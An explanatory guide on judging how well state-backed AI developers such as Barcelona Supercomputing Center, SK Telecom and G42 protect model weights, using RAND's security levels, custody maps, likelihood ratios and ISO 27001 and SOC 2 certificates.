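# Assessing the security of state-backed AI developers from public evidence

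## What is being judged and why little of it is public

A growing number of the organisations that train AI models are state-backed, meaning that a government owns them, mainly funds them or has formally selected them for the purpose. Like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other commercial laboratories, these developers hold files that criminals, rivals and foreign intelligence services may want to copy. Most publish little about how they guard those files, so a ministry choosing a partner or a researcher comparing countries has to infer a developer's security from indirect evidence such as certificates, audit reports, breach notices, job adverts and the developer's own statements.

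### Model weights and what a thief gains

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in ordinary files, which run to terabytes for the largest models. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It gives an estimate of half a cent or less per thousand tokens for running a model (a token is a word or part of one). These figures are old, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running one makes theft attractive.

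Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen training technique can improve many generations of models, but only for someone who has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many safeguards are also in the weights or in layers closely tied to them, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted copy. It adds that a hostile state could wipe out years of technological advantage by stealing weights. That last concern applies mainly to the most capable models, because a thief gains less from a national model that trails the best commercial ones and nothing from weights the developer has already made public.

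### Posture and proxy

A security posture is how well an organisation's people, systems and procedures would resist a given attacker at a given time. Defences that would stop an amateur can still fail badly against a foreign intelligence service. Nobody observes a posture directly, so even insiders have to estimate it, and RAND calls deciding which real systems meet which requirements challenging and even controversial. Outsiders rely on proxies, which are public facts that correlate, strongly or weakly, with the posture. An advert for a security engineer, for example, is direct evidence only of recruitment. The developer may protect its model weights well, or its security team may have just lost its only engineer.

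An unfavourable finding can count for more than a favourable one because an attacker needs only one route to the weights. RAND stresses that strength on one route does not make up for a gap on another. However well the main server is protected, an attacker could still steal a forgotten copy from a weaker one. That server may belong to another organisation, such as a cloud provider or a partner university. Any organisation whose systems hold a copy is a custodian of the weights, whether or not it trained the model. A favourable proxy usually covers only one of many routes, while an unfavourable one can be enough to show that security is inadequate, provided it concerns a system that leads to the weights.

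### Four kinds of state-backed developer

The simplest case is the Technology Innovation Institute, a government institute in Abu Dhabi that trains the Falcon models. It describes itself as part of the Abu Dhabi Government's Advanced Technology Research Council, and the council says that government founded it.

Barcelona Supercomputing Center, home of the MareNostrum supercomputer, is a public research centre. The Spanish government owns 60% of it, the Catalan government 30% and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia 10%, according to the centre's *The consortium*. The three owners signed a financing agreement in December 2020, which the centre describes in its 2023 accounts.

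G42, the Abu Dhabi group behind the Jais Arabic models, is harder to classify. Associated Press (2024) identified its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, as the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. The Abu Dhabi Media Office also calls him Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and lists Microsoft as a minority shareholder in G42. The American investment firm Silver Lake, which bought into G42, listed the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance and the chief executive of Mubadala among G42's directors. Mubadala describes itself as a sovereign investor that earns returns for the Government of Abu Dhabi. The radio station Hit 96.7 reported that it took a stake in G42 in 2020 but did not disclose the size. According to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*, the company started in 2018 under the Sheikh's own Royal Group, and its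 main funding has always come from the Emirates. Family money and state money are difficult to tell apart here. "State-linked company" is about the strongest label the public record supports, because it shows that officials are in charge of G42 but not that the state owns most of it.

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, is privately owned and publicly traded. It counts as state-backed because the country's science ministry selected it in August 2025 as one of five teams to build national foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models. Its link to the state is this programme, which a firm can leave or be dropped from.

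Mistral, the Paris developer, is a borderline case. France's public investment bank holds a minority stake and French public bodies buy its models, but most of its capital comes from private investors, including foreign ones. The state is therefore neither its owner nor its main funder. Careful assessors could disagree about whether official favour amounts to formal selection, and they should state which judgement they made.

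How much public information there is depends partly on the kind of developer. A Spanish public consortium publishes its accounts and ownership shares, while G42, as Middle East AI News notes, rarely gives figures even for investments in its own shares.

### Five levels, five attackers

An assessor needs a scale to judge whether a developer is secure enough. The usual scale comes from RAND, which defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. It matched each level to an operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which describes an attacking operation of a certain skill, budget and duration. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both sets of definitions unchanged in 2026.

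| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 (OC1) | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 (OC2) | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 (OC3) | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access and far fewer resources |
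| SL4 (OC4) | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 (OC5) | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. SL5 is also defined with less confidence than the levels below it. Systems at SL1 through SL4 can "likely" thwart their attackers, or most of them, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

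RAND based the levels on a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, which it compiled from published cases and interviews with 32 experts and sorted into nine categories. Some are common, such as unpatched software and reused passwords. Others involve suppliers, bribed or blackmailed staff, signals leaking from equipment and, in the most extreme cases, armed break-in and military takeover. The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic defences. RAND then placed each countermeasure at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for state services, so a developer worried only about criminals could overlook all eight.

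The scoring assumes that a foreign state is stealing in secret, which may not hold for state-backed developers. RAND warns that organisations will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. A government that also owns the developer may not need to break in.

SL2 is good ordinary practice, applied everywhere. The weights are kept on servers rather than laptops, a management system holds the encryption keys, and the organisation logs every sensitive interaction. Its threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND names them as one of the biggest risks for a system at this level. SL3 adds protection against insiders. Authorised staff may reach the weights only through a software interface designed to make copying hard, and the developer runs a programme to detect insider threats. The developer also gives an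 elite outside team access to the design and the code, and pays it to try to break in.

SL4 relies on hardware for protection where SL3 relies on software. The developer isolates the storage, installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave it, and, where available, uses confidential computing so that the processor protects the weights even while using them. The number of independent security layers rises from two to four. SL4 also requires vetting investors and others in positions of influence, which is awkward for a company whose chairman is a national security adviser.

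Outsiders cannot see much of this. SL2 includes a programme that pays strangers to report bugs, which is necessarily public, but a rate limiter in a locked room is not visible from outside. Higher levels have less public evidence and less expert agreement. RAND's interviewees largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Experts could therefore dispute a claim that a developer "is at SL4" even with full access to its buildings.

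### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has since begun to set out what SL5 would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips, so that a laboratory could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls.

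The design starts from a network with no outside connection. This network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Only people with the highest of five vetting grades may enter the protected zones unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Traffic between sites on the wider network passes through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers in case one has a flaw.

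At each enclave's boundary, hardware limits how fast data can flow out. This is meant to work because a model's weights are far larger than its useful output. If the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were 100 kilobytes per second, copying them out would take about 230 days, even if no alarm went off. Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap fails if the weights are not much larger than the outputs the developer needs, and that other controls must then replace it.

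The draft protects research, software, and the models' inputs and outputs as well as weights, because its main use case is a laboratory close to automating AI research. It leaves large questions open, including whether private employers can vet staff well enough without government help and whether any long-distance link can withstand attack by a leading state. A state-backed developer might have an advantage over a commercial one in vetting if its government lets it use its clearance system, though this is conjecture. Money alone would not close the remaining gaps for any developer. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial AI chips fall short of the requirements, and that the chipmakers' threat models exclude physical attack.

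In 2026, SL5 is a target whose standard has been only partly drafted. The draft thanks contributors who include security chiefs or their deputies at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former security chief from Google DeepMind, but helping to write a standard does not show that a developer meets it. It names no one as an employee of a state-backed developer, though the list of contributors was unfinished and includes only those who agreed to be named.

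### Reasons for silence

Keeping security details secret can help protect a developer's systems. RAND accepts that developers hold security information they cannot responsibly share, and its SL4 benchmark has them designate the details of their weight protection as sensitive. This is a sound reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, such as a diagram of the storage network, but it doesn't extend to facts that would be of little use to one, such as the name of the firm that audited the network. A developer with no security measures to describe can also cite secrecy as easily as one with many.

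Demand for security evidence is also weak. Corporate buyers send long security questionnaires to companies that sell access to their models, but a research centre that gives its models away has few such buyers. G42 and SK Telecom do have large customers, but those customers will mostly ask about the security of their own data, not of the model weights. Pressure from a party with leverage can change this. In December 2023, G42's chief executive said the company could not "work with both sides", and Associated Press reported that it would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers because of American concerns.

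Few laws require developers to describe how they protect weights, and commercial developers often stay silent too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers commit to securing weights against crime syndicates and insiders, roughly the threat SL3 is meant to counter, while others have made no public security commitments.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

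The likelihood ratio gives a way to handle silence, and every other proxy, without treating it as proof or ignoring it. It is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

The new odds of the claim are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds, even if it looks impressive.

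Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a developer protects its weights at SL3 or better, and the developer has published nothing on the subject. If 60% of developers at SL3 or better would stay silent, compared with 90% of those below it, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67. The silence therefore counts slightly against the developer, lowering the odds to 1 to 6 and the probability to about 14%.

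These numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025, so nobody can check such estimates against outcomes. Writing them down still shows how much depends on the share of compliant developers assumed to stay silent. If the claim were SL4 instead, where discretion is part of the benchmark, perhaps 85% of developers who met it would stay silent. The ratio would then be 0.94, and the same initial 20% estimate would barely change. An assessor may multiply the ratios of several proxies together only if each adds something new once the others are known, so a certificate and the press release announcing it count as one proxy.

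## Deciding which organisation, systems and attacker to assess

A likelihood ratio is useful only if the claim is definite enough to turn out false. "This laboratory is secure" is too vague, because a laboratory may keep copies of its weights in several places, so two assessors who agree on every fact could still give opposite answers. An assessor should instead use a claim that names an asset, a custodian, an attacker and a date, such as "the unreleased checkpoints on this cluster would resist an OC3 attacker today". A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some stage of training, and the custodian here is whoever runs the cluster.

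### Turning the question into a claim

A security claim should specify the asset first, because the other choices depend on it. "The weights" can mean the finished model, checkpoints saved during training, versions tuned for particular customers, or a model still being trained. The claim should also state what the attacker wants to do. Copying a file and secretly altering it are different attacks, and a developer may be ready for only one of them.

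The assessor should choose the attacker based on the value of the asset. If anyone can download a model, a slightly newer version of it hardly justifies a million-dollar operation, so OC2 may be a fair test. A version tuned for a defence ministry could attract a foreign intelligence service, which suggests assessing against OC4. For a state-backed developer, the assessor should also state whether the claim covers access by the developer's own government, which may be able to get the weights by asking.

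"Would resist" can reasonably be read to mean that the attack is more likely to fail than succeed, following RAND's use of "likely". An OC3 operation can last several months, so the date in the claim is when the attempt starts.

Before gathering evidence, it helps to imagine a bad discovery and ask whether it would change the answer. If vandals defaced a research centre's website, that would be nearly decisive evidence against the claim that "the website would resist an OC1 attacker". It would barely change the estimate for a claim about checkpoints on the cluster, unless the web server shares passwords or a network with the cluster. A claim is still too vague if no imaginable discovery would change the estimate.

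### The custody map

To find the custodians, the assessor draws up a custody map, which lists every organisation that holds or might hold a copy of the weights. The assessor asks who trains the model, who owns and runs the computer, who hosts the finished model, and which partners hold copies. Each answer needs a source, a date and a mark of "confirmed", "probable" or "unknown". "Unknown" is more useful than a guess because it shows where nobody can yet make a claim.

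Secrecy is harder to keep when more organisations hold copies. If four organisations hold copies, the assessor gives each a 90% chance of resisting the attacker, and their defences fail independently, the chance that all four resist is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If they share a weakness, such as the same supplier of remote-access software, the chance is closer to 90%. It can never be higher than the chance that the weakest organisation resists.

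### Spain's public models

Barcelona Supercomputing Center documents its models unusually well, which makes them a good case to start with. They come in two overlapping families, Salamandra and ALIA. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), which the centre trained from scratch. ALIA is the national project the Spanish prime minister announced in January 2025. The centre coordinates the project, which is entirely publicly funded, according to the centre's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025).

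The first entry on the map, the organisation that trained the model, is easy to confirm for a recent ALIA version, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA 40b instruct 2606*. Its model card, the descriptive page that a developer publishes with a model, lists the language modelling team of the centre's AI Institute as author and names the centre as "owner and creator".

The computer is MareNostrum 5, which the centre says is a EuroHPC supercomputer that it hosts and operates. EuroHPC is the European Union's joint supercomputing venture, so the centre is not the only body with an interest in the machine. According to the card, the part of the machine with graphics processors has 1,120 nodes, and the two final stages of training used 8 and 12 of them, leaving about 99% of that part free for other people's work. A claim about "MareNostrum 5" is therefore too broad, and a better one names the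 storage area and user accounts that hold the ALIA files.

The finished model is on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website run by an American company. The file listing, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b*, is tagged "Region: EU", which presumably means the files are stored there, but the American company still runs the site. Other hosts include Opper, whose page *ALIA 40B Instruct 2601* advertises paid access to an earlier version through one European route.

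Partners' access to unreleased weights is the hardest entry to fill in. The centre thanks three Spanish partners in a related project, CENID, HiTZ and CiTIUS, along with NVIDIA engineers whom its team met regularly. It describes the contributions in general as mainly data, knowledge transfer or technical support. None of these requires a copy of unreleased weights, although an engineer who helps to fix a training run may well get access to the machine. A fair entry is therefore "possible, unconfirmed", and an email to the contact address on the model card might settle the question.

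An attacker may still have unreleased weights to steal. According to the card, the team generated training data using earlier public releases and "a selection of internal ALIA model checkpoints", so unreleased weights existed at least when the team wrote the card. If they match the published model, each checkpoint has 40.4 billion parameters at two bytes each, or about 81 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The draft SL5 standard relies on limiting the rate of outgoing data, but even a limit of 100 kilobytes per second would delay the theft of one checkpoint by only a little over nine days.

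The assessor can now write a usable claim: "the internal ALIA checkpoints that Barcelona Supercomputing Center stores for its own use would resist an OC3 attacker in November 2026". The centre's security certificate is relevant to this claim only if its scope includes the systems that store those checkpoints.

### What open release changes

*Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, says open-weight models have "no undo button". Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, copy and pass them on indefinitely. A claim about the secrecy of a published version is then pointless, because no attacker needs to steal it. This applies to both Spanish families, since the centre released all the Salamandra models and ALIA-40b under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use.

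Unpublished versions are a separate matter, and their value to a thief varies. A thief would gain little from an internal Barcelona Supercomputing Center checkpoint made between two public releases. Nobody would need to steal a checkpoint to get a model without safeguards, because the centre has already published one. Its *ALIA-40b Model Card* warns that the base version has not been aligned with human preferences. A future, new-generation model would be worth more. So might an old checkpoint that had memorised personal data the centre later removed from its training set.

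Tampering is the larger concern for an open model, since one altered file can reach everyone who downloads the model. An attacker could change the weights on the cluster before publication, take over an account that publishes them, or offer a doctored copy elsewhere. An early snapshot of the ALIA-40b listing shows 11 contributors and 50 recorded changes, and an attacker could gain access through any contributor who can still edit the files. The listing also gives each version an identifier, which lets a user fetch exactly the same files again but doesn't prove that they are the ones the centre trained.

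Third-party copies add to the problem. *ALIA 40b instruct 2601 GGUF* is an outsider's compressed version, available in sizes from about 13.5 to 40 gigabytes. Its page lists about 46 billion parameters, while the centre's own card for a later version of the model lists 40.4 billion. The discrepancy is probably a harmless mistake, but anyone who downloads such a copy is relying on an outsider's work and description.

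A claim about tampering might be that an OC2 attacker could not replace the ALIA files on Hugging Face without the centre noticing within a day. Outsiders could test part of this claim if the centre published digital fingerprints of its files on its own website, because anyone could then compare them with the files on Hugging Face. They could not check a claim about secrecy this way, because a thief copies the files and leaves the originals in place.

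### SK Telecom

SK Telecom also publishes its main models, but custody is spread across far more organisations. It leads a consortium of eight, which Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push* lists as SK Telecom, the games company Krafton, 42dot, Rebellions, Liner, SelectStar, Seoul National University and the technical university KAIST.

The owner of the computer is uncertain. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run of about 73 days that started on 1,024 Nvidia H200 processors and grew to 1,536. In explaining why the work ran slower than planned, the report notes that network performance varies in managed cloud environments and gives an Amazon networking product as an example. This is only a hint that the computer was rented from a cloud provider, perhaps Amazon. For the successor, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a budget of about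 70 days on 512 newer B200 processors.

According to SK Telecom's *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026), the government's model project uses the company's own cluster, Haein. The government also supplies computing to the three teams still in the project. It planned to raise the supply from 768 B200 processors in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 per team in the second, at a rental cost of some 40 billion won per team for six months, according to 서울신문's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026). The A.X K2 run may therefore have used Haein or a machine that the state rents from someone else. The entry should stay at "unknown" until a contract or a company statement shows which machine was used.

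The evidence on partners is better, and it shows how to tell a custodian from a user. SK Telecom gives three start-ups access to A.X K1 through an API, a software interface that returns answers without handing over the weights, so those firms are not custodians. Krafton, by contrast, is a custodian. SK Telecom states that Krafton's speech model builds on A.X K2 Light, a smaller model, and the link to the finished product leads to Krafton's own Hugging Face page. It is hard to see how Krafton could have built and released the speech model without the weights of A.X K2 Light.

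The Ministry of National Defense has three compressed versions of A.X K1, and SK Telecom wants to supply A.X K2 as well. SK Telecom's head of model development said that defence customers use the models inside closed systems on their own premises (안, 2026, *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨"*). The ministry then has to protect its own copies, and evidence about SK Telecom's security is little guide to how well it does so. Losing one of these copies would matter little if they are only compressed versions of a public model, but it could matter a great deal if anyone has trained them further on military material.

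### G42

The group's Jais models need a separate entry for each version, because tampering is a concern for all of them but theft is a concern only for those that G42 keeps to itself. The map should also record where the copies are. Microsoft would be a custodian if G42's weights were stored on its cloud, but its minority stake in G42 does not make it one.

Two other models that an assessor might credit to G42 show why the question "who trains?" comes first. *K2-Think* (2025) presents an open-source reasoning system, and *K2-V2* (2025) describes its model as "360-open" in its title. (Neither is related to SK Telecom's A.X K2.) The assessor cannot assume that G42's security is relevant to either model before establishing whether G42 trained it, paid for it or supplied the computing.

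K2-Think's makers built it on Qwen2.5-32B, an existing open-weight model, so much of what a thief would get was public before they began. They run it on hardware from the American chipmaker Cerebras. The custodian depends on whether that hardware is in Cerebras's building or someone else's, and an assessor can't tell which from the name of the chip.

### Open and closed models in late 2026

| Developer | Weights public | Not public, or not confirmed as public |
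|---|---|---|
| Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Salamandra (2, 7 and 40 billion parameters); ALIA-40b, base and tuned versions | Internal ALIA checkpoints; any model now in training |
| SK Telecom | A.X 3.1; A.X K1; A.X K2 and a compressed edition; audio and vision components; Krafton's speech model | A.X K2 Light; an image-and-text model in preview; the defence versions; later work on A.X K2; the planned successor |
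| G42 | K2-Think and K2-V2, if G42 has a part in them; any Jais version with a public download | Any Jais version without one |

The SK Telecom row changes quickly. 서 (2026) reported in *SKT, 'A.X K2' 경량화 모델 무료 배포…"AI 생태계 활성화 기여 목적"* that the company released the compressed edition for free in August 2026 while still testing A.X K2 Light with partner firms. The smaller model is not among the links listed in SK Telecom's announcement of A.X K2, which is weak evidence that it is closed. In October the company began working with university researchers on the model's mathematical reasoning, according to 심, in *SKT, 서울대·KAIST와 AI 수학 추론 강화...난제 해결 도전*, so newer checkpoints probably exist by now. The successor, which SK Telecom plans to scale to around a trillion parameters, is likely to be the asset most worth protecting, at least until the company publishes it.

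### Judging the wrong thing

The most common mistake is to judge the parent organisation instead of the laboratory. SK Telecom runs a national mobile network, and most public evidence about its security concerns phones and subscribers. That evidence bears on the model weights only where the mobile business and the laboratory share staff, passwords or networks. The same problem arises with G42, where a safety framework or certificate in the group's name may not cover every company that trains a model. An assessor can also define the organisation too narrowly and miss companies that oversee the data centres. The Korea Times' *SKT's operating profit up over 1,000%, turns to black in Q3* (2026) reports that SK Telecom set up two wholly owned subsidiaries, SK Hyper and SK Horizon, in July and August 2026 to oversee its AI data centres. A certificate in SK Telecom's name may not cover either.

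Assessors also wrongly credit the developer with the security of its cloud host. If Amazon did host the A.X K1 run, Amazon's security certificates would cover its buildings and its management of the machines, but SK Telecom would still have decided who held the passwords and where the checkpoints went afterwards. Similarly, a security failure at Hugging Face would not be evidence that Barcelona guards its internal checkpoints badly, though it would be directly relevant to whether the public files are authentic.

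SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on last year's cluster of H200 processors and planned to train A.X K2 on B200s, possibly in a different building under a different operator. A favourable inspection of the first cluster would provide almost no evidence about the second, and inspecting both would still leave out the data centres that SK Hyper is building in Ulsan and Seoul. The list of systems to assess may soon change again, because the government plans to cut the project to two teams in early 2027. If SK Telecom is not one of them, it may lose the state-funded processors and have to move its unreleased weights elsewhere.

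## Reading ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports

Once a claim specifies an asset, a custodian, an attacker and a date, the first evidence an assessor finds is often a badge on the custodian's website. Governments have their own schemes, such as France's SecNumCloud and Spain's ENS, but the two most common badges come from private auditors. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service provider's controls. In both cases the organisation chooses what the auditor examines, so the assessor has to find out whether the audit covered the systems that hold the weights.

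### How an organisation earns an ISO 27001 certificate

ISO 27001 applies to a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation handles security. The organisation first decides which of its activities the system will cover. It then assesses the risks by listing what could go wrong and estimating how likely and how harmful each event would be, and decides which risks to reduce and which to accept. It chooses controls to reduce the risks and compares them with the 93 controls in an annex to the 2022 edition (37 organisational, 8 about people, 14 physical and 34 technological). It may leave out a control if it can justify doing so, and it records which controls apply, which do not, and why in a statement of applicability.

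The number of controls a company applies is not very informative. Google applied all 93, according to the *Certificate* (2024) from EY CertifyPoint, an Amsterdam certifier. Holistic AI, which helps firms govern their AI, reports 92 in its *Trust Center*. But a control on access to information can mean a password at one company and a hardware key plus a second person's approval at another, and both would count as one control.

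The audit has two stages. In Stage 1 the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the organisation is ready. In Stage 2 the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The organisation has to correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year. The software company Salesforce describes this cycle in *ISO 27001*.

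No step in this process specifies which attackers the developer must defend against. A developer could consider theft by a foreign intelligence service, conclude that stopping it would cost too much, have a senior manager accept the risk, and still pass. The auditor checks that the developer used a sound method to assess and treat its risks, but doesn't test whether the defences would hold against an OC3 or OC4 operation. EY CertifyPoint gives a similar warning in its disclaimer on Google's certificate, noting that it works from samples and gives no assurance on the organisation's performance.

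The certificate also covers the management system, not anything the company sells, so an AI model cannot be ISO 27001 certified. The *Certificate of Registration* issued by the American certifier Schellman to the telecoms company Lumen does not allow Lumen to use it to label products, processes or services. Companies often describe their certification less precisely. One passage in OpenAI's *Trust Portal* calls the products ISO 27001 certified, while another correctly describes the certificate as covering a management system for certain services.

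### SOC 2 Type I and Type II

SOC 2 comes from the American accountancy profession. The company describes its system, and an accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls meet the chosen criteria. The security criteria are compulsory, and the company can add criteria for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Confidentiality is probably the most relevant addition for model weights, if the company treats the weights as confidential information within the system it describes.

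A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures found. Suppose a departing engineer must lose access to the cluster within a day. A Type I auditor would check that this rule exists and that there is a procedure for applying it. A Type II auditor would sample engineers who left during the year and compare their departure dates with the dates their accounts were closed.

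A Type II report is therefore better evidence, but only for the period it covers. OpenAI had one report for January to June 2025 and another for July 2025 to June 2026, with no gap between them. An assessor working in October 2026 still has no audited evidence from these reports for the three months since June. Companies often cover the months since their last report with a letter from management, whose claims no auditor has tested.

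An ISO 27001 certificate may be a single page that anyone can read, whereas a SOC 2 report is long and usually available only to customers or under a confidentiality agreement. That makes SOC 2 more informative for a ministry negotiating a contract than for an outside researcher, who may learn only that a report exists. The accountant can issue a report with a qualified opinion or a list of failed tests, so the existence of a report doesn't mean the result was clean.

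An assurance report under the international standard ISAE 3000 can serve a similar purpose. The Danish university computing service GenomeDK has published one, PwC's *Independent service auditor’s ISAE 3000 assurance report on IT general controls* (2025), which covers the design and operation of controls from September 2024 to August 2025. Since a publicly run computing centre can publish its auditor's report, a state-backed developer that refuses to do so on security grounds should be able to explain which details would help an attacker.

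### Six things to check

An assessor can answer most of their questions by reading a good certificate. DNV's *Management System Certificate* (2026), issued to the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, is a convenient example because it covers a research organisation rather than a software vendor.

The assessor first compares the legal name on the certificate with the custodian on the custody map, because the certificate belongs only to the legal entity it names. SINTEF's certificate, for example, gives a name and a street address in Trondheim.

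The scope sentence comes next and states what the management system covers. SINTEF's is "Applied research, technology, and innovation", which names broad activities but no systems, so a reader can't tell whether it includes a particular computing cluster. GenomeDK's is more useful. Its scope in PwC's *Certificate* (2025) is a hosting service that provides computing power and storage, which is close to what someone assessing the security of model weights needs to know about.

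The list of sites, often in an appendix, narrows the scope further. Google's 2024 certificate lists more than a hundred data centres individually and describes them as "selected production infrastructure". Its London data centres are numbered (1) to (6), with (2) missing. The building may have closed or the number may have been skipped, but if an assessor's custody map included that building, the certificate would not cover it.

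The certificate should also cite a dated or numbered version of the statement of applicability. Google's certificate cites the version dated 11 August 2023. If a developer later supplies a statement with a different date, the auditor may have examined a different set of controls from those it lists.

The certifier needs checking too, since any firm can print a certificate. Accreditation means that a national body has examined the certifier's competence. Google's *ISO 27001 Certification* states that the Dutch Accreditation Council accredits the company's certifier, EY CertifyPoint, and that the council belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, whose member states recognise the certificates. Without accreditation, an outsider lacks the main reason to trust an audit, though the audit may still have been sound.

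The last things to check are the certificate's dates and the edition of the standard it cites. SINTEF's certificate runs for three years, from 28 March 2026 to 27 March 2029. The issue date alone can mislead, because reissuing a certificate doesn't restart the three years. EY CertifyPoint reissued Google's in January 2024, but it expired on 14 May that year. GenomeDK's certificate refers to the 2013 edition. Certifiers had to move their clients to the 2022 edition by the end of October 2025, so that certificate can't be current in the form published.

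### The Danish Centre for AI Innovation

The Danish Centre for AI Innovation (DCAI) is majority privately owned, although it owns and operates Denmark's national AI supercomputer, Gefion. DCAI's *The World’s Most Powerful AI Capabilities* lists the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish foundation, as majority owner and the state's Export and Investment Fund (EIFO) as minority owner. Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Danish Centre for AI Innovation* puts EIFO's share at 15%. According to a presentation by Bache (2024), a scientific director at the foundation, the foundation initially committed 600 million kroner and EIFO 100 million, about 14% of the total.

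The state therefore neither owns the centre nor provided most of its initial money. The centre's business is also renting out computing, so a custody map would usually show it as a possible custodian of a customer's weights, not as the developer. Its certificate is still worth reading because state-backed developers may well train on machines like the centre's.

DCAI announced in December 2025 that it had achieved ISO 27001 certification. The announcement gives much less than a certificate would.

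| Check | SINTEF's certificate | DCAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name | SINTEF, Trondheim | DCAI, without the full company name as certified |
| Scope sentence | Applied research, technology and innovation | A description running from data centre to internal processes, but no scope sentence |
| Sites | In an appendix | None |
| Statement of applicability | Cited | Not mentioned |
| Certifier | DNV Business Assurance, named as accredited unit | "An independent firm" |
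| Dates | 28 March 2026 to 27 March 2029 | No start or expiry date |

DCAI's description of the scope is promising. It refers to the centre's infrastructure, its data centre environment and the processes that protect customers' workloads, and it mentions model security among the uses for which certification matters. If the certificate's scope statement matches this description, the certificate covers the place where a customer's weights would be held. But a press office can describe a scope more broadly than the certifier wrote it, and elsewhere DCAI lists ISO 27001 among European regulatory frameworks, although it is a voluntary international standard.

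The missing list of sites matters more here than for a company in its own building. The foundation announced that Digital Realty, a global data centre provider, would host Gefion. Digital Realty may therefore be responsible for locks, guards and visitor records, so an assessor concerned about physical access needs its certificate for the building as well as the centre's own.

DCAI reported passing Stage 1 on 23 October 2025 and announced its certificate on 18 December, eight weeks later. The Stage 2 auditor therefore probably had a short history of records to sample, and the first surveillance audit would be stronger evidence. The short interval is not improper, and a new organisation with one main machine has less to document than an old one. DCAI also reports completing two ISAE 3000 audits, one of cybersecurity and one of privacy, and describes its controls as working in practice, but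 it does not state the period the auditors examined.

An assessor could fairly record this as "certificate claimed, scope probably includes the cluster, not verified". The centre provides audit reports and certificates to customers and partners through an online trust centre, so a prospective customer could fill in most of the missing entries in an afternoon.

### A certificate in the wrong name

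The British certifier BSI lets anyone look up its certificates by number. Certificate IS 825023 belongs to Mistral Data Limited, a different company from the Paris AI developer Mistral, but someone collecting evidence about the developer could easily confuse the two. The certificate is for ISO 27001:2022 and runs from September 2025 to September 2028, so it passes the checks on edition and dates.

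The Mistral Data certificate does not match Mistral AI on name, address or scope. The holder is at Eastcastle Street in London. The scope sentence describes cloud software that brings together data for visualisation, alerts, reports and analysis, and does not mention training or serving language models. Mistral Data and Mistral AI are different companies. A doubtful case would also require a search of the company register for a common parent.

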